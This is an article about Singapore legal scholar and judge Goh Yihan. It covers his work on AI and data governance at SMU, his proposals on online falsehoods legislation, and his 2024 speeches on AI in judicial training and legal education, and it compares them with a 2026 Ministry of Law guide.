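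In June the school won S$4.5 million, its largest research grant since it opened in 2007, according to Singapore Management University (2018). The money paid for a Centre for AI and Data Governance, with Goh as its first director. When the centre opened in September, it had not yet hired anyone, but Singapore Management University (2018) listed eight projects on subjects including privacy, driverless vehicles, dispute resolution and AI's effect on Singapore's workforce. In *Speech by Associate Professor Goh Yihan*, Goh (2018) told the launch audience that AI would challenge the way the law assigns liability and change people's work "beyond expected job losses". He also called himself an optimist at heart.

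Two more ventures followed in 2020, and he was less directly involved in them:

| Venture | Start | Size | Who ran it | Goh's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for AI and Data Governance | September 2018 | S$4.5 million over five years | Goh at first | Led the bid and was the first director |
| Centre for Computational Law | April 2020 | S$15 million over five years | Lim How Khang | Dean of the school that housed it |
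| Bachelor of Science (Computing & Law) | August 2020 | 21 students in the first intake | Lim How Khang | Dean of one of the two schools that offered it |

Goh directed the AI centre until March 2020, according to a copy of his CV on Coursalytics, a site that lists courses. Singapore Management University (2020) announced the computational law grant that same month. The main project was a programming language for writing laws and contracts as code, so that a computer could carry them out reliably. Wong Meng Weng, who had co-founded the legal technology start-up Legalese, led the research. The other investigators included Lau Kwan Ho, who later wrote the 2025 contract chapter with Goh.

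The degree is mainly for people who want to work in technology and need to know some law. Singapore Management University (2019) expected graduates to take jobs such as legal technologist, risk manager and IT auditor, and planned to admit 30 to 50 students in the first year. Singapore Management University (2021) reported a first intake of 21.

Ordinary law students got more electives on technology. In the Ministry of Law's *The Rise of Legal Technology* (2020), Goh said that students needed a working knowledge of subjects such as AI, finance and the world economy, and that they spent 25% of their curriculum time outside law. That figure covers every non-law subject, so it gives little indication of how much students learned about technology.

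### Evidence on online falsehoods

In March 2018, while the grant bid was pending, Goh gave evidence to a parliamentary committee considering how to deal with deliberate online falsehoods. In *Written Representation 129*, Goh (2018) tested Singapore's existing laws by applying them to three incidents abroad.

In the first, someone using the name "Rebecca Riviera" claimed on Facebook that Hurricane Irma had killed thousands of people and that the authorities were hiding it. One video had five million views. Goh thought prosecutors in Singapore could charge such a person if they could prove she knew the claims were false. But they would first have to find out who she was, or whether she was a bot, and a prosecution would not necessarily get the posts removed. A court could order a correction under the Protection from Harassment Act, but only for an individual the falsehood was about, not for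 the government. The media regulator could act without a court, but probably not against a personal page, and it was unclear whether its powers covered Facebook.

In the second incident, documents supposedly proving that Emmanuel Macron had a secret offshore account began circulating on an online forum two hours before a televised debate in the 2017 French presidential election. A candidate in Singapore could have applied for a correction, but might not have got one before the vote. The third incident involved a Japanese blogger who invented stories about a murder case to earn advertising money. Goh concluded that the existing laws had limits "of scope, speed and adaptability".

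He went further when he appeared before the committee a week later. According to the summary by the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods (2018), he called for a new law with two stages. The government would act quickly to remove a falsehood or stop it spreading, and the person who made the statement could then go to court to show it was not false. He also wanted the law to cover people who help circulate falsehoods. He said free speech was important but not absolute, and that legislation would not work without public education.

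The argument for letting the government act first is that courts are slow. But the government may itself be the target of the statement, as in the hurricane case, and Goh's scheme leaves the speaker to prove the point in court. The Macron example also supports an argument against the scheme, because if officials wrongly removed a true story two hours before a debate, a judge would probably rule too late to help.

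The committee made 22 recommendations that September, including new laws to stop falsehoods quickly (Tan, 2018, *Here are the 22 recommendations by S'pore "Fake News" Committee*). Goh told the press that the committee recognised the need for "a nuanced approach". In 2019 Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, which lets a minister issue a direction first and the recipient appeal to the High Court afterwards, the same order Goh had proposed. His influence on the Act is hard to judge because several other witnesses called for fast-acting legislation on the same day as he did.

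### Training judges

Goh (2024) discussed what judges should learn about AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Training and Education*, which he delivered as a High Court judge at a conference in New Delhi on 13 April. He thought general familiarity mattered more than mastering one product, since no front-runner had emerged. He put more weight on the tools' limits, relying on guidelines from the New Zealand courts. A chatbot is not a search engine and does not answer from an authoritative database. Its training data may not represent local conditions, and its answers may be biased.

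He then relayed two worries from an article by the legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman. The first was that lawyers who leave research to AI may lose their skills, much as pilots who rely on automation get less practice at flying and may struggle in an emergency. Because judges often start as lawyers, the bench could lose those skills too. The second was that appeals might no longer have a purpose if every lawyer and judge had AI, since appeals exist partly to correct errors. Goh did not predict that either would happen, but he thought the judges who set policy should know about them. The second worry seems stronger if the AI still makes mistakes, because an appeal court is less likely to see what the first court missed if both rely on the same system.

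Goh himself contributed a story about a computer mouse he had bought on Shopee, an online shop. He posted it back for a refund, but the seller reported that the envelope was empty. Shopee's system required evidence, and all he had was a photo of the envelope with a bulge that, he argued, was the mouse. The system rejected his refund request without giving reasons, and he could not appeal to a human. He eventually wrote to the seller, who said he understood. That gave Goh "some closure", though he does not mention getting his money back.

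Goh told the story to argue that people need humanity from a court as well as a decision. The story supports that point quite well, because the seller's reply helped without changing the result. But much of his frustration came from getting no reasons and no way to appeal. A designer could add both to an automated system, and a human official who gave neither would have been just as annoying.

He was more enthusiastic about using AI for teaching. Judges could practise on AI avatars playing witnesses and lawyers, and AI might even listen to a real trial and give the judge feedback, if someone could solve the privacy problems. He compared this with chess, where research had found that computers helped players who had few human partners, but that those players did not learn to exploit human mistakes. That is a serious drawback for trial judges, who spend much of their time assessing people.

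### Advice to law students

Goh reused much of this material when he spoke at SMU on 17 October 2024, organising it around what young lawyers should reinforce, learn and unlearn.

They should reinforce critical analysis, creative problem-solving and care for clients. His example was Donoghue v Stevenson, which established a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people one could foreseeably harm. The lawyers had to analyse the existing cases and find a new basis for liability, and somebody had to tell Mrs Donoghue that the court had ruled in her favour. He added ethics, which he called "non-negotiable".

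They should learn to use AI tools, write good prompts and spot wrong answers. They should also follow the legal questions AI raises, such as who owns what it creates. The UK Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that an AI could not be an inventor under the Patents Act, and he set out proposals for protecting AI-made work anyway.

His advice on unlearning is the least developed part. He told students to give up old ways of absorbing information, but then mostly repeated the New Delhi passage on avatars and personalised teaching, adapting it for them. He identified almost no habits they should drop.

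Much of the speech came from other people, as his footnotes make clear:

| Claim in the speech | Whose claim it was |
|---|---|
| A good lawyer needs three core skills | Christian Sundquist, in a 2018 blog post |
| An AI tool called CoCounsel reads 100 pages in three minutes, against one to four hours for a lawyer | Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel |
| Legal AI is "not going to do legal reasoning" | Zach Warren of the Thomson Reuters Institute |
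| The danger is humans becoming machines | James Allsop, an Australian judge |
| AI does not make lawyers redundant | Goh |
| Lawyers must never pass off AI's work as their own | Goh |

In New Delhi, Goh presented the three skills as areas to focus on because AI could not replicate them. Sundquist wrote the blog post about them four years before ChatGPT came out, so it is not evidence about what generative AI can do, though they may still be good skills to have.

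Goh said that legal research and writing was the most important subject he took at law school, because it taught him to structure an analysis. His tutor told the class that a reader should be able to understand a good research memo from its table of contents, and Goh still follows that rule when he writes judgments.

### Will AI replace lawyers?

Goh said, "I would like to think that AI does not make lawyers redundant". He expected AI to take over routine work and leave lawyers with the parts of the job that law school had trained them for.

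People around him had been less sure. When SMU announced the computing and law degree in 2019, it said technology could "support or even replace lawyers" in core tasks such as reviewing and drafting documents. In May 2020 an audience member asked a panel Goh was moderating whether lawyers would become irrelevant. The notes in the Law Society of Singapore's *LRD Colloquium 2020* (2020) show that most panellists thought lawyers would be fine if they adapted, although one, Ko Cheng De, warned that later advances might change this. The notes include no answer from Goh.

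Goh predicted that the essence of being a lawyer would survive, but the profession could still have fewer jobs. By the vendor's figures, CoCounsel is 20 to 80 times faster than a lawyer, not counting the time someone needs to check its answers. If that is even roughly right, a firm could review the same documents with far fewer people. Jobs might not fall if clients asked for much more work, but Goh did not discuss demand.

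The remark about legal reasoning now looks wrong, because some of the work AI does for lawyers is legal reasoning in any ordinary sense. Warren also said that AI would not do case strategy, but by March 2026 the Ministry of Law's *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026) listed preparing litigation strategies and evaluating likely outcomes among the tasks for which lawyers might use generative AI. Google's legal department has one tool that drafts contract clauses and internal advice notes, and another that recommends changes to an agreement based on how much risk the company will accept. The law firm Allen & Gledhill collected more than 100 possible uses and built its own language model around the most promising ones.

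The ministry still maintained that these systems do not truly "think" but predict likely sequences of words. That claim is about how the systems work internally, and clients will care more about whether the advice is right. The ministry was more persuasive in warning that the systems can invent legal authorities, and that lawyers can make this much rarer but cannot eliminate it.

None of this settles how AI will affect lawyers' jobs. The ministry's examples come from organisations describing their own use of AI, and include no figures on accuracy, hours saved or the number of lawyers they employ. The best support for Goh's view is that lawyers remain legally responsible for their work whatever tools they use, so clients will still need a qualified person to take responsibility for it. But one lawyer with good tools might take responsibility for work that used to need several.

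Goh gave both speeches before he became a Deputy Attorney-General in January 2025, so they are evidence of his views on the tools of 2024. He may have changed his mind since.

### How his advice compares with the 2026 guide

The ministry's non-binding guide is for anyone who handles legal work in Singapore, including students. Its main advice, which is close to Goh's, is to understand the limits of AI, learn to write prompts, check the results and keep up core legal skills. The guide is not quite independent support for his views, because the Singapore Courts and a research centre at his old law school both contributed to it.

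Goh told students to treat AI output as they would any source whose reliability they had to confirm. The Ministry of Law gives more precise advice, recommending that lawyers match the amount of checking to the risk. A lawyer should review anything that goes into a court filing or legal advice, while occasional checks may be enough for low-risk tasks whose results are easy to correct.

Goh and the ministry differ more on disclosure. Goh's rule that lawyers must never pass off AI's work as their own sounds absolute. The ministry asks lawyers to consider telling clients when AI does a substantial part of the work, affects the fee or handles data in a way the client might not accept. In court, lawyers have to identify their use of AI and explain how they checked it only if asked, but they must be ready to do so. The ministry's approach is easier to follow because AI is now part of ordinary office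 software, and it may be hard to tell whether the lawyer or AI wrote a sentence.

The biggest gap in Goh's speech to students is that he did not mention confidentiality. It is one of the ministry's three main principles, along with professional ethics and transparency. A trainee who pastes a client's contract into a free chatbot may expose it to people outside the firm, even if the trainee checks the answer carefully. The ministry advises lawyers to keep confidential material out of free tools or, if they must use them, to remove names and amounts and turn off the settings that let the provider train on their data.

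The ministry shares the worry about junior lawyers that Goh took from Zuckerman. It wants training to teach them to assess, challenge and refine what AI produces, so that using AI strengthens their skills. It is less clear how they will learn to recognise a bad draft if AI writes most of the first drafts they would once have written themselves. Goh's idea of practising with AI avatars is at least a partial answer, since students could make mistakes without hurting a client.
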